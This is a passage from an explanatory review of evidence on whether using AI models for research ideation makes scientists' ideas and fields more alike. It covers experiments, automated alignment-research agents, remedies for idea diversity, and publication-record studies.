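The average leaves out the diversity results from Anderson, Meincke and Ashkinaze and their colleagues. Including Ashkinaze's result would move it towards zero.

Hedges' g also doesn't measure how many distinct ideas a group lost. A 0.87-point rise in similarity, like the one for the stories, would be half a standard deviation if the scores' standard deviation were 1.74, but only a tenth if it were 8.7. A small shift can therefore produce a large g if the ideas were all about equally typical to begin with.

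### Gains for the user and losses for the group

Doshi and Hauser compare their result to a social dilemma, in which each person gains by making a choice, but everyone is worse off if they all make it. Suppose a field has a hundred researchers. Using a model makes a researcher's idea worth 1 point more, but each person who uses it lowers the value of all hundred researchers' ideas by 0.02 points, because the ideas overlap more. Someone who starts using the model gains 0.98 points, whatever the others do. If all hundred use it, each gains 1 point and loses 2, so everyone ends up 1 point worse off. A researcher who then stops using the model loses the 1-point benefit, while the other 99 users still lower the value of that researcher's idea by 1.98 points.

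More generally, let b be the user's own gain, c the loss that each user causes to every member of the group, and n the number of members. There is a dilemma when

c < b < nc.

The experiment with stories measured the gain in ratings and showed that overlap increased, but it did not measure c, because raters judged each story separately and no story lost value for resembling others. Scientists may also lose more from overlap themselves than the example assumes, since journals reward whoever publishes first. But researchers often learn of an overlap only when the others publish, too late to avoid it.

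For research proposals, even the benefit to the people using AI is uncertain. Chen, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Better Ideas*, had 35 student teams write one-page proposals on set questions about language processing and machine learning, and revise them a week later. On a five-point scale, human reviewers rated proposals from teams that used AI 0.04 points higher than those from all-human teams (confidence interval −0.31 to 0.40). Revising a proposal raised its score by 0.18 points on average. The comparison between the teams is weak, though, because for 19 of the 20 questions only one kind of team wrote proposals.

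Researchers could still have reasons to use AI. In the same study, students who had worked with AI rated it more helpful than they had expected. GPT-4.1, acting as a reviewer, also scored the AI-assisted proposals 0.18 points higher than the others, although the human reviewers saw almost no difference. If funders let models screen proposals, applicants could benefit from AI help even if it doesn't improve their ideas.

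Real funding decisions provide some evidence of such a benefit. Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants, study finds* (2026) describes an analysis of proposals to the US National Institutes of Health. Proposals with stronger signs of AI-assisted writing were four percentage points more likely to win funding, and they tended to resemble projects the agency had already funded. This is only a correlation, and someone who gets help with the writing may have had the idea alone. But if AI does improve an applicant's chances, applicants would be rational to use it even if the agency's funded projects became more alike.

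### From volunteers to scientists

Most of the experiments tested ordinary volunteers on short tasks, with models that are now old. Sun et al. (2025) point out in *How and for whom using generative AI affects creativity* that almost all earlier studies of language models and creativity used single, isolated tasks. Ashkinaze's volunteers spent an average of 144 seconds on each answer, while a scientist may spend years on a project and knows much more about what others have already tried.

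One experiment in the meta-analysis comes closer to real research. In *How Experience Moderates the Impact of Generative AI Ideas on the Research Process*, Doshi, Chai and Troebinger (2024) had 310 people from universities work on research proposals, some of them with ideas from GPT-4. Calculations by Holzner and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the effect on diversity. All six diversity experiments had about the same weight, and leaving out the one with the smallest drop moves the average only from −0.86 to −0.95 standard deviations. The smallest drop must therefore have been about 0.4 standard deviations, and the drop in this experiment was at least that large. So AI ideas evidently make research proposals by university participants more alike too, although writing a proposal in an experiment is very different from committing to a project.

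Experts may gain less from a model's ideas and so have less reason to follow them. Doshi and Hauser's participants took a creativity test before writing their stories, in which they named ten words as different from one another as possible. GPT-4's ideas raised the novelty of low scorers' stories by up to 10.7%, but made almost no difference to the highest scorers. Holzner and colleagues found a clear gain in creativity for lay people but not for people from academia or business. However, their academic category includes people who wrote stories for online studies, so it doesn't represent working scientists well. *The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process* also criticises how this literature defines "expertise", which can mean job seniority, experience with a task or even age.

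People who benefit less from a model don't necessarily use it less. The highest scorers asked GPT-4 for ideas about as often as everyone else. Ashkinaze and colleagues also found that when AI ideas were labelled, volunteers copied them more for the harder objects. This is very weak evidence because there were only five objects, but if the pattern holds more generally, people might rely on a model most for difficult problems such as choosing a research project.

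Everyone in an experiment also answers the same question. Scientists bring different problems and data to a model, so their ideas should overlap less, as they did in the pilot with 24 researchers.

Scientists also discard most of their ideas, and the effect depends on which ones they keep. Suppose each of the hundred researchers in the opening example considers ten ideas, three from a model and seven of their own, and picks one at random. The share who follow the model, *u*, is then 0.3. By the earlier formula, the model adds about 25 matching pairs, compared with 277 if everyone followed it. The next table shows what happens if researchers favour one kind of idea over the other.

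| How likely researchers are to pick a given model idea, compared with one of their own | Share who follow the model | Additional matching pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Half as likely | 18% | 9 |
| Equally likely | 30% | 25 |
| Twice as likely | 46% | 59 |

Experts who recognize the ideas a model suggests most often as obvious would be in the top row. But if the model's ideas are more polished and seem more feasible, even experts could be in the bottom row. Their preferences may also change over a longer project. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) notes that researchers' judgments shift as they gain experience and encounter new information. After seeing early results, two people who started with the same idea can move in different directions, or both can find the same alternative more promising.

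Repeated use could instead make a model's influence last. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, gave 61 students creative tasks every day for a week. From the second day to the sixth, about half of them could use ChatGPT, and their ideas were better than the other students' but also more alike. On the seventh day, nobody had ChatGPT and the advantage in quality disappeared. A month later, the students thought of uses for a sponge, again without ChatGPT. The former users' ideas had an average similarity of 0.39, compared with 0.33 for the other group. On the first day, before anyone had used ChatGPT, the figures had been 0.35 and 0.36.

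If this result is right, a model could keep influencing researchers' ideas after they stop consulting it, and records of who uses AI on a project would miss some of its effect. But the evidence is limited. The follow-up used a single object, and with only about 30 people in each group, a few students who thought alike could account for much of the difference. The students had also spent five days practising this kind of task with ChatGPT, so they may have picked up more from it than a scientist who asks it for a project idea once or twice a year.

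## Ways of getting more varied ideas from the same models

The evidence so far suggests that homogenization depends a great deal on how people use the models. One model's research proposals became far more varied once each agent had its own topic. An experiment on AI alignment research tested whether agents with different starting points also get better results.

### Nine research agents, with and without directions

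*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 working in parallel on an open problem in alignment. The problem, weak-to-strong supervision, is to train a capable model using only a weaker model's judgments. It stands in for a future in which people supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. In this study, both models were small, and their task was to pick the better of two chatbot answers. The weak model labelled the training examples, often wrongly, and the copies of Claude looked for ways to train the strong model well despite these mistakes.

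The score was the performance gap recovered,

PGR = (strong model's score − weak model's score) / (best possible score − weak model's score),

where the best possible score is what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct labels. If the weak model gets 60% right and the best possible score is 80%, a method that reaches 75% has a PGR of 0.75.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes two teams of AI agents. Each agent proposed its own ideas, ran experiments and posted its findings on a shared forum. One team of nine received no further guidance. In the other team, each agent also received a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data.

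To track variety, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families of methods, such as data filtering, ensembles and self-training (in which a model learns from its own predictions). They computed the Shannon entropy of the families that the agents were working on at each point, which can be expressed as an effective number of families. If nine agents work on nine different families, the effective number is 9. If five of them move to self-training and the other four stay on separate families, it drops to 3.7.

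The undirected agents soon concentrated on a few families, especially self-training, while the directed agents stayed spread out. The directed team also improved faster and finished higher, with a PGR of 0.97 after five days and about $18,000. The undirected team reached almost three times the human baseline of 0.23, or below 0.69. That baseline was the best result of two researchers who spent seven days tuning four existing methods. The agents had 800 hours between them and could invent new methods, so beating the baseline is less informative than the difference between the two teams.

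### Why the directions may have helped

The model's own preferences probably explain part of the undirected agents' convergence. The agents could read one another's findings, so they may also have copied whatever worked first. But Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas before any experiments began, when there were no results to copy, and that pool was heavily skewed towards self-training too. Extra rounds of sampling, checking and debate reduced the skew but did not remove it. This evidence comes from preliminary runs. Agents that started from the pool also made much less progress, partly because many ideas that sounded sensible did not work.

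It is less clear that variety caused the higher score. Each condition had only one team, and because the agents shared their findings, one lucky discovery could have raised a whole team's score. The directions may also have helped by suggesting useful methods, such as interpretability tools or reweighting. A better test would run several teams per condition and give some teams equally good advice that pointed every agent in the same direction. The measure of variety is also imperfect, because Claude sorted the ideas into families and might have overlooked differences within a family.

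*Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) also cites an earlier finding that research agents with more diverse ideas do better on MLE-bench, a set of machine learning competitions. But in those competitions, as in weak-to-strong supervision, a program can score every attempt. Wen and colleagues write that it is debatable "whether we need taste or just diversity", where taste means a sense of which ideas will work. Diversity may well be enough when a score quickly identifies the best of many attempts. Anthropic says it chose weak-to-strong supervision because it has a single objective measure of success, which most alignment problems lack. Without such a measure, researchers might get more varied ideas but not know how to compare them.

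Even with a score to guide them, the agents found methods that did not always work in other settings. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics but 0.47 on code. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it gained only half a point, which was within the noise.

People are also harder to direct than agents because they can ignore a direction they dislike. But they should need less help to pursue different ideas, since researchers already differ in training, data and interests, whereas the nine agents were identical apart from their instructions.

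### Personas

A persona is a description of a character for the model to play. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* extended Doshi and Hauser's story experiment by replacing the single prompt behind GPT-4's suggestions with ten personas, which differed in cultural background, interests and style of thinking. For each persona, the model wrote 30 plots about an adventure on another planet.

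Plots by different personas had an average cosine similarity of 0.829, compared with 0.874 for plots by the same persona and 0.910 for plots from the original prompt. The difference between 0.829 and 0.874 is the best estimate of what the personas contributed. The difference from the original prompt also reflects a newer model and a different procedure, because each persona wrote its plots in one long list, while the original prompt was run 30 separate times.

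People then wrote stories with or without these plots. The table shows how the similarity of their stories differed from that of stories by people who worked alone. The differences are multiplied by 100.

| | Original experiment | Ten personas |
|---|---|---|
| One idea available | +0.87 | −0.49 |
| Up to five ideas available | +0.72 | −0.36 |

Neither of the new differences is statistically significant, and 97 stories are too few to reliably detect a small effect. Still, given these results, the personas are unlikely to have raised similarity as much as the original prompt did. Nobody rated the new stories for quality, so the personas may have preserved variety but helped each writer less.

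Evidence on research ideas comes mainly from studies of dialogues between AI agents. In *Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation* (2025), more varied personas, more agents and longer exchanges each increased the diversity of ideas. But *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that conversation can reduce diversity when agents write research proposals together. Adding agents therefore doesn't reliably increase diversity by itself, and how they interact also matters.

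### Asking for many ideas at once

A simpler method is to ask for a list. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, collected 50 answers to each of many open-ended requests, using 18 open models. A randomly chosen model gave about 14 distinct answers when asked for one at a time, and about 28 when asked to list every answer it could. But the average quality fell from 4.9 to 3.7 on a ten-point scale, and on another set of questions the listed answers were about two thirds shorter.

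In verbalized sampling, the user asks for several answers and the probability of each, such as five jokes about coffee and how likely each one is. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that the most typical reply to such a request is a varied set, while a request for a single joke typically gets a stereotypical one. In their tests on poems, stories and jokes, verbalized sampling made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking directly. One preference-trained model kept 24% of its base model's diversity when asked directly for poems, and 67% with verbalized sampling.

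People who compared pairs of answers also found them more varied. They used a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| | One answer at a time | A list | A list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Asking for a list produced nearly all of the improvement for jokes, while adding probabilities produced almost all of it for stories. Liu and colleagues found that adding probabilities did no better than asking for every possible answer, and sometimes did worse. Zhang and colleagues saw larger gains in more capable models, which might explain part of the disagreement. Neither team tested these methods on research ideas.

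A varied list for each user does not guarantee a varied field. Suppose each of the hundred researchers in the opening example asks for twenty directions and gets the five common ones plus fifteen of the forty others. If the researchers choose at random from their lists, the chance that two of them pick the same direction falls from 7.6% to 2.7%. But if they all choose at random among the five common directions, perhaps because these sound most feasible, the chance rises to 20%. The longer list then makes the problem worse, because everyone sees all five.

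### Searching for neglected combinations

*The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) tried to find research directions that make sense but that existing researchers are unlikely to propose. It broke 16,068 papers on language models into 273 recurring building blocks, such as a training technique or a way of evaluating a model, and counted any combination of three blocks as an idea.

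They then trained two small models. One estimates coherence, meaning how plausibly the three blocks could appear together in a paper. The other estimates availability, meaning how close the combination is to what groups of existing authors already work on. Their "Alien" sampler ranks all 3.35 million combinations by

F = 0.3 × coherence − 0.7 × availability,

with both scores standardized, and keeps the top 300. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose combinations from the same list of blocks, either in 300 separate requests or all in one. The effective number of ideas in the table is a Vendi score, and a near-duplicate is an idea that shares at least two blocks with another.

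| Source of the 300 ideas | Effective number of ideas | Ideas with a near-duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, separate requests | 56.5 | 96% |
| Claude, one request | 197.9 | 82% |
| Gemini, separate requests | 97.4 | 94% |
| Gemini, one request | 182.7 | 94% |
| Alien sampler | 225.2 | 51% |
| Random combinations | 250.4 | 8% |

The sampler's ideas were about four times as diverse as those Claude gave in separate conversations, but asking Claude for all 300 ideas at once closed more than four fifths of that gap. This is strong evidence that much of the repetition comes from how people use a model. But the hundreds of researchers in a field normally use models in separate conversations, as in the first row. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that diversity dropped sharply when each idea for a new product came from a separate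 session.

Random combinations were the most varied, so keeping ideas good is harder than making them varied. Ten people with postgraduate degrees rated ten ideas per method. The sampler's ideas and Claude's separate ideas tied at 4.03, ahead of random combinations (3.75) and Gemini's ideas (3.68). It seems unlikely that random combinations are really better than Gemini's choices. Claude wrote up the ideas for every method and may have made even the random ones sound reasonable. A company that sells research-discovery tools also backed the work by Artiles and colleagues, two of whom co-founded the company.

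The more a ranking favored unavailable ideas, the fewer of its top picks appeared in papers the following year. Using only data from before 2025, Artiles and colleagues ranked all possible combinations and checked how many of the top 10,000 appeared in papers from 2025. Ranking by coherence alone, they found 762. The number fell to 31 with a weight of 0.6 on unavailability and to zero with a weight of 0.9. Ideas that nobody is in a position to propose should take longer to appear, but so should bad ideas, and one year of papers is not enough to tell them apart.

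Varied ideas can also become similar once work on them begins. When an automated system refined the ideas and ran experiments, eight of Claude's ten projects ended up centred on interpretability, up from two at the start. None of the sampler's ten projects centred on it.

The sampler ranks the combinations in the same order for every user, so people would have to divide the list among themselves instead of all taking the top suggestion. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* describes a system that does something similar. For each of 95 AI researchers, a model writes several research directions based on a detailed profile. The system then picks one per researcher, with a penalty for resembling a direction already picked for someone else. This lowered the average similarity between a direction and its closest neighbour from 0.663 to 0.608, and kept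 99.9% of the fit between directions and researchers. A language model scored the fit, so the researchers themselves might judge the loss to be bigger.

### Showing people the common answer

*Seeing the Hivemind* (Khan and Wester, 2026) presents an interface that sends the user's request to a small open model twelve times and plots the answers on a map, with a yellow zone marking where they cluster. The user can then move a slider to get answers further from this consensus.

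At the slider's strong setting, answers were 85–167% further from the consensus than ordinary ones, depending on the type of task. In creative writing, the distance from the consensus rose by 85%, but the average distance between answers rose by only about a fifth, from 0.40 to 0.49. People who all avoid the same cliché may therefore still write fairly similar answers.

Sixteen people tried the interface. Eleven said they would use the strong setting's answers for most of their tasks, compared with three for ordinary answers. But before Khan and Wester explained the yellow zone, six people thought it marked the best answers, and only four understood it correctly. If researchers made the same mistake, such a map could lead them to favour the most common idea. A plain label such as "common answers" would probably help.

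Researchers can get some of the same information without special software by asking a model the same question in several fresh conversations. If the same project keeps coming up, other people have probably seen it too.

### Working alone first

Researchers could also write down their own ideas before they consult a model. They then have something to compare the model's suggestions with, and the model has more to work from than a bare request for a project. By the earlier formula, halving the share of researchers who follow the model's suggestions removes three quarters of the extra matches.

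The direct evidence for this advice is thin. Terwiesch and colleagues compared several ways of generating product ideas and found that people working without AI produced the most diverse ideas. A procedure in which people identified problems and a model proposed solutions came second. This suggests that letting people choose the problem preserves much of the variety, which fits the finding that evidence for clustering is weaker when models choose only the methods. But the result may not apply to scientists choosing projects, because the participants were students thinking up products. People who work alone may also fall back on whatever is fashionable in their field, in which case a model's suggestions could make their ideas more varied, as they did in Ashkinaze's experiment.

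### Who pays for variety

All of these methods have a drawback for the user, such as extra time, expense or lower average quality, while most of the benefit goes to other people. This is the same social dilemma as the decision to use a model in the first place. Suppose, with the earlier numbers, that a remedy takes 0.5 points from its user but spares each of a hundred researchers, including the user, a loss of 0.02 points. The field as a whole would gain 1.5 points, but the user would lose 0.48 points.

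This may be too pessimistic, because a researcher who avoids a crowded idea is also less likely to lose a race to publish it. One of Khan and Wester's participants asked, "Why would I write a story that 500 other people already did!" Knowing which ideas are crowded is therefore of some use to the individual researcher, though less to one who expects to win the race or thinks that reviewers will prefer a familiar topic. Terwiesch and colleagues cite older brainstorming research that found people stick to familiar approaches without suitable incentives.

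Anthropic had no such conflict with its nine agents, since it paid for all of them and wanted only the best result. A laboratory that runs many agents will therefore probably give them different directions out of self-interest. Nobody directs independent researchers in this way, but the companies that supply their models could do something similar by varying the suggestions that different users receive.

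Whether companies would want to do this depends on what their users like. In 6,874 pairs of equally correct answers, Zhang and colleagues found that people tended to rate the more typical one as more helpful. Khan and Wester found the opposite tendency, but they had only sixteen participants, who had come to do creative work.

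## What publication records show about search engines, machine learning and chatbots

Even if models propose similar ideas and researchers adopt them, a field will not narrow if something else, such as reviewers who want novelty, offsets the effect. Experiments with volunteers leave out most of these possible offsets. Publication records reflect all of them, because they show what whole fields ended up studying. But it is seldom clear from a paper where its idea came from, so researchers have to infer a technology's influence from the timing of a change, or from differences between people who use it and people who don't.

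### Online journals and search

The same worry arose when journals moved online. *Electronic Publication and the Narrowing of Science and Scholarship* (Evans, 2008) linked citations from a database of 34 million articles to records of which journal issues were available online between 1998 and 2005. It compared each journal and subfield with itself as more back issues came online, adjusting for the year, paper length and the number of references per paper.

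As more articles became available online, scientists cited fewer different articles, and the ones they cited were more recent. Evans's model predicts that putting five more years of issues online, both free and by subscription, would cut the number of different articles cited from about 600 to 200 for a typical journal and from 25,000 to 15,000 for a typical subfield.

Citations also became more concentrated. Evans measured concentration with the Herfindahl index, the chance that two random citations point to the same article. With ten more years of issues available by subscription, the predicted index for a typical journal rises from 0.088 to 0.105, which lowers the effective number of articles (1 divided by the index) from 11.4 to 9.5.

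Evans attributes this to searching having replaced browsing. In a library, someone looking for one article turns past many others and ends up citing a few of them. A search skips those articles, and links lead to papers that other people already cite. Scientists therefore learn the prevailing opinion sooner and are more likely to follow it, while findings that don't quickly catch on are forgotten. The Scholarly Kitchen's *online journal paradox* (2008) attributed the effect more specifically to the tools that came with online access, such as ranking by relevance or citation count. A chatbot that recommends papers could have a similar effect.

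Critics disputed both the narrowing and the harm. In *Are Online and Free Online Access Broadening or Narrowing Research?*, Harnad (2008) replied that scientists used to cite whatever their institutions could afford, and could now choose the best work from everything. If so, citing fewer articles could be an improvement. Evans's counts do not show whether the neglected articles deserved more attention.

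*The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900–2007* (Larivière, Gingras and Archambault, 2008) counted the citations that 27 million papers received within a few years of publication, and found that citations had become less concentrated. In medicine, 80% of citations went to the most cited 24% of papers from 1990 and to the most cited 33% of papers from 2005. This share of papers rose from 23% to 28% in the natural sciences and engineering, and from 19% to 28% in the social sciences. The proportion of uncited papers fell, except in the humanities.

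The two results can both be true. Because science is growing, a subfield that cites 10,000 different articles one year might cite 15,000 a decade later if its journals stayed in print only. If online search cut the later number by a fifth, the subfield would cite 12,000, which is more than it cited a decade earlier but fewer than it would have cited with print alone. Evans reports that the number of different articles cited rose every year, and claims only that it would have risen more without online access.

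Larivière and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis left out online availability. They argue that most journals were online by then, so a large effect should have shown up in the totals, and conclude that Evans's finding was marginal or an artefact. This is a reasonable objection to effects as large as those he predicts, but other trends could have hidden a smaller one. For example, longer reference lists leave fewer papers uncited even if nobody's habits change, and only Evans adjusted for their length. A letter in *Science*, *Literature Citations in the Internet Era* (2009), also argued that his data did not support his conclusions.

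The debate about chatbots faces the same difficulty, since a field could become more diverse every year and still be losing diversity to them.

### Papers that use machine learning

Evans later worked with Hao and two other colleagues on the largest study of AI and scientific diversity, published in *Nature* in January 2026. They examined 41.3 million papers published since 1980 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They used a language model to identify papers that used AI from their titles and abstracts, and found 310,957, or 0.75% of the total. The model's labels agreed well with those of human experts.

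Within each discipline, they compared the knowledge extent (the largest distance from the centre) of equally sized samples of papers with and without AI. The median extent was 4.63% smaller for papers that used AI. The difference appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. The AI papers also had lower entropy, which means they were more concentrated.

According to the study's abstract, AI adoption shrinks the range of topics that scientists study by 4.63%. The comparison does not support a claim that strong. The figure is a difference between two kinds of paper, and does not mean that science as a whole covers 4.63% less than it did before AI. Papers that share any method tend to resemble one another, partly because their abstracts use the same technical terms. Papers that rely on electron microscopes would probably also cover less ground than a random sample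 of science, but few people would conclude that the microscope had narrowed science. To show that AI has narrowed science, one would need to know what its users would have studied without it.

Hao and colleagues also measured how often papers that build on the same work cite one another. If *n* papers cite a study, and *k* of the pairs among them are linked by a citation, then

follow-on engagement = 2*k* / (*n*(*n* − 1)).

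Ten papers form 45 pairs, so if citations linked nine of those pairs, engagement would be 20%. Average engagement was 22% lower for papers that cite AI research. Hao and colleagues interpret this as a sign of "lonely crowds", in which many people work on a popular topic without paying attention to each other.

Another explanation is that AI papers are useful to people who have little in common. Two biologists may use the same program to predict protein structures, one to study malaria and the other to study plants, and have no reason to cite each other. The study also found that the papers citing an AI paper spread over a 3.46% wider area than those citing other papers, which supports this explanation.

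As evidence of duplicated work, Hao and colleagues point out that the closest pairs of papers that don't cite each other are much closer than the closest pairs that do. But their sample had about ten times as many pairs without a citation, and the smallest distance in a larger sample will usually be smaller. The typical pair without a citation was farther apart than the typical pair with one.

The third result is that citations were more concentrated in a few papers among AI papers than among the rest. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every paper receives the same number of citations and approaches 1 if a single paper receives them all, was 0.754 for AI papers and 0.690 for the rest. This concentration of attention could strengthen the feedback loop described earlier. However, famous papers can inspire very different projects, so unequal citations do not by themselves imply that people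 study the same things.

### Topics with plenty of data

To find out why AI papers concentrate where they do, Hao and colleagues compared topics that attract a lot of AI research with topics that attract little. Topics with more available data attracted more AI research, which makes sense because machine learning needs many examples to learn from. A topic's existing popularity, the impact of its papers and its priority for funders made almost no difference. Hao and colleagues worry that science will neglect questions with little data, including some about the origins of natural phenomena.

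Scientists have reasons to move towards such topics. Those who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, received almost five times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. Some of the difference surely reflects who chooses to use AI. An advantage remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, but they write that they "cannot fully identify the causal linkage" between AI adoption and scientific impact. It is also unclear how many AI users moved away from topics with little data, and how many already worked where data was plentiful.

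If people do change topics for this reason, it is because a method works better on some problems than on others. That could happen without chatbots, and most of the papers predate them. The most common methods include support vector machines and convolutional neural networks, which sort data or recognize patterns in images and cannot suggest a project. Large language models are among the fifteen most common methods, and the results for papers since 2023 look similar to the earlier ones, but Hao and colleagues call that part of the analysis preliminary.

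The classification is also a poor measure of whether researchers took advice from AI. A paper by a radiologist who trains a neural network to read X-rays counts as an AI paper, even if the idea was entirely her own. If a chemist asks ChatGPT for a project and carries it out with ordinary laboratory methods, the paper doesn't count unless its abstract mentions AI. If chatbots were giving thousands of chemists the same idea, most of the resulting papers would be in the comparison group, and the AI papers would look broader by contrast.

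The study is therefore fairly good evidence that machine learning draws effort towards certain topics, as Messeri and Crockett feared, but very weak evidence about brainstorming. Publication records from after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 are more relevant to brainstorming.

### What people read and cite with chatbots

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, tested whether chatbots lead scientists to the same famous papers. They used records of 246 million views and downloads from arXiv, a large preprint archive, including the search engine each reader came from. In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot based on GPT-4 to its search engine Bing. Kusumegi and colleagues measured how what Bing users read changed after that date and subtracted the change among Google users over the same period, which should remove trends that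 affected both groups.

Compared with Google users, Bing users opened books 26.3% more often. The papers they opened were slightly newer and had fewer citations, the opposite of what we would expect from popularity bias. The comparison assumes that the two groups would have changed in the same way without the chatbot, which may not hold if the chatbot attracted new and more adventurous users to Bing. The records also cover everyone who came from Bing, whether or not they had used the chatbot.

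Kusumegi and colleagues studied 2.1 million preprints from 2018 to June 2024. They counted researchers as adopters from the first abstract whose wording suggested help from a language model, and compared the change in their references with that of similar researchers who had not adopted. Adopters became 11.9% more likely to cite books, and the works they cited were about four months younger and had 2.3% fewer citations on the study's logarithmic measure.

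These differences are small, but even finding none would be informative, because adopters would have started citing much more famous works if many of them had copied references that a model gave from memory. They probably used models mainly to improve their prose, or found papers with search tools.

It is less clear that adopters' reading became more diverse. Kusumegi and colleagues treat younger references as a sign of a more diverse knowledge base, whereas Evans treated them as a sign of narrowing, and neither interpretation is obviously right. Adopters could also cite papers with fewer citations on average and still converge, since a chatbot could send every user to the same little-known paper. Testing this would require pooling adopters' references and measuring how much they overlap. Kusumegi and colleagues also say they do not identify a cause, and their data end before models that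 reason at length or carry out long literature searches became available.

### Scientists who publish in more fields

*Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) followed 775,323 scientists, most of them in biomedicine. It sorted each paper into one of 26 broad fields, such as medicine or engineering, and extended the 2011–2022 trend to predict what would have happened if nothing had changed.

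| | 2022 | 2025 | 2025 compared with the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fields in which the average scientist published that year | 2.3 | 2.8 | +15.6% |
| Scientists who published in a field new to them | 30.4% | 35.5% | +23.2% |
| Index of how varied and distant a scientist's fields are | 0.176 | 0.199 | +13.0% |

People who publish more papers usually appear in more fields, and Kusumegi and colleagues found that adopters posted between 36% and 60% more preprints, depending on the archive. Zheng and colleagues' sample adds to the problem because it includes only scientists with at least three papers in a biomedical archive from 2023 to 2025. But the increase they found remained when they compared each scientist with their own earlier record and adjusted for the number of papers.

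After 2022, papers in the major fields also became more evenly spread over about 3,700 narrower topics (the Gini coefficient of papers per topic fell). This is stronger evidence than individual broadening, which can happen while a field narrows. Scientists who published outside their main field also spread more evenly over the other fields. Both results are evidence against collective narrowing, at least at the level of topics.

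A wide range of topics can hide convergence in method, however. If a hundred teams test the same chatbot on different diseases, their papers may fall under a hundred topics even though they share one idea. Zheng and colleagues found that combinations of biomedicine with technical fields, especially engineering, grew the most, which would fit the spread of a few popular techniques.

It is also uncertain whether chatbots contributed to the change. Zheng and colleagues used the wording of each scientist's papers to estimate how much AI had contributed to the writing. They then matched heavy users with scientists who showed little sign of AI help but were similar in career stage, field, type of country and number of publications. The heavy users were already publishing in more fields years before ChatGPT existed, and the gap widened after 2022. Zheng and colleagues conclude that scientists who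 already published in many fields were more likely to adopt AI, and that adopting it may then have reinforced their habits.

A simple effect of AI doesn't explain the pattern across careers either. Younger scientists' papers show more signs of AI writing, but mostly senior scientists' new papers moved further from their earlier work. Perhaps only senior scientists are free enough to act on what they learn from a chatbot, or the cause may be something else, such as changes in funding or the growth of remote collaboration after the pandemic. The average scientist's collaborators also came from more fields than expected from the trend, so some of the new fields may come from co-authors.

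Writing style gives some indication, though an imperfect one, of whether researchers brainstormed with AI. Zheng and colleagues cite a survey of 816 scientists in which those who wrote with AI were 2.2 to 5.6 times as likely to use it for other research tasks, including framing ideas.

### Topic diversity across whole disciplines

*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of field-wide narrowing so far. It used the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 to measure whether random pairs of papers had become more alike, without separating AI users from non-users.

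They described each paper by how often it uses each of several million terms, most of them scientific. If P and Q are the resulting distributions for two papers, and M is their average, the Jensen–Shannon distance between the papers is

√(H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q)),

where H is the Shannon entropy, here with logarithms to base 2. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for papers with no terms in common. Two papers that each use two terms equally often, and share one of them, are √0.5, or about 0.71, apart. Real papers chosen at random from a discipline share very little, so their average distance is around 0.98.

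The table shows how quickly this average changed in each discipline, in thousandths per year.

| Discipline | Until 2022 | After 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science | −1.86 | −1.13 |
| Mathematics | −0.16 | +0.25 |
| Physics | −0.27 | −0.12 |
| Health sciences | −0.18 | −0.66 |
| Life sciences | −0.15 | −0.52 |

Mathematics and physics barely changed. Computer science became more uniform, but its diversity was already declining in 2015, and the decline slowed slightly after chatbots arrived. Bekkerman and colleagues attribute the decline to the rise of deep learning and later generative AI as subjects of research. "Language model" rose from 970th to 28th among the discipline's most common terms between 2015 and 2025. Language models are central to this convergence as a subject of study, which needn't involve anyone asking them what to work on.

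Before any correction, diversity in the health and life sciences appeared to fall much faster after 2022. Much of the new similarity came from standard passages about licences, ethics approval and author contributions, which more and more journals require. Removing 105 such phrases eliminated most of the decline, and the table shows what was left. A study that compared only the raw texts could easily have mistaken the change in journals' requirements for an effect of ChatGPT.

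The correction may also have removed some real similarity, because the list includes phrases such as "study design" and "statistical analysis" that can describe the research itself. In the health sciences, some effect may remain after the correction. One test favoured a faster decline by about 7 to 1, but that evidence disappeared when Bekkerman and colleagues left out 2025. The life sciences data were too noisy to support much of a conclusion either way.

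A flat trend in the average distance between papers is less reassuring than it looks, though a change as large as the one in the opening example would have been obvious in the physics data. In that example, consulting the models raised the chance that two researchers choose the same direction from 2% to 7.6%. Suppose that two papers on the same research direction are 0.80 apart, and any other two are 0.98 apart. The average distance would then fall by 0.056 × 0.18, or about 0.010. The physics data are precise enough to rule out an additional drop of more than about 0.0006 by 2025.

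But the hundred researchers in the example all work in one field, and physics contains many. If physics had a hundred fields of equal size, only 1% of random pairs would come from the same field, and the drop would be 0.0001. Every field could have narrowed as much as in the example without detectably changing the average. Researchers usually tell a model what field they are in, so we would expect brainstorming to cause narrowing within fields. Detecting it requires comparing papers within a single field.

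### How the results fit together

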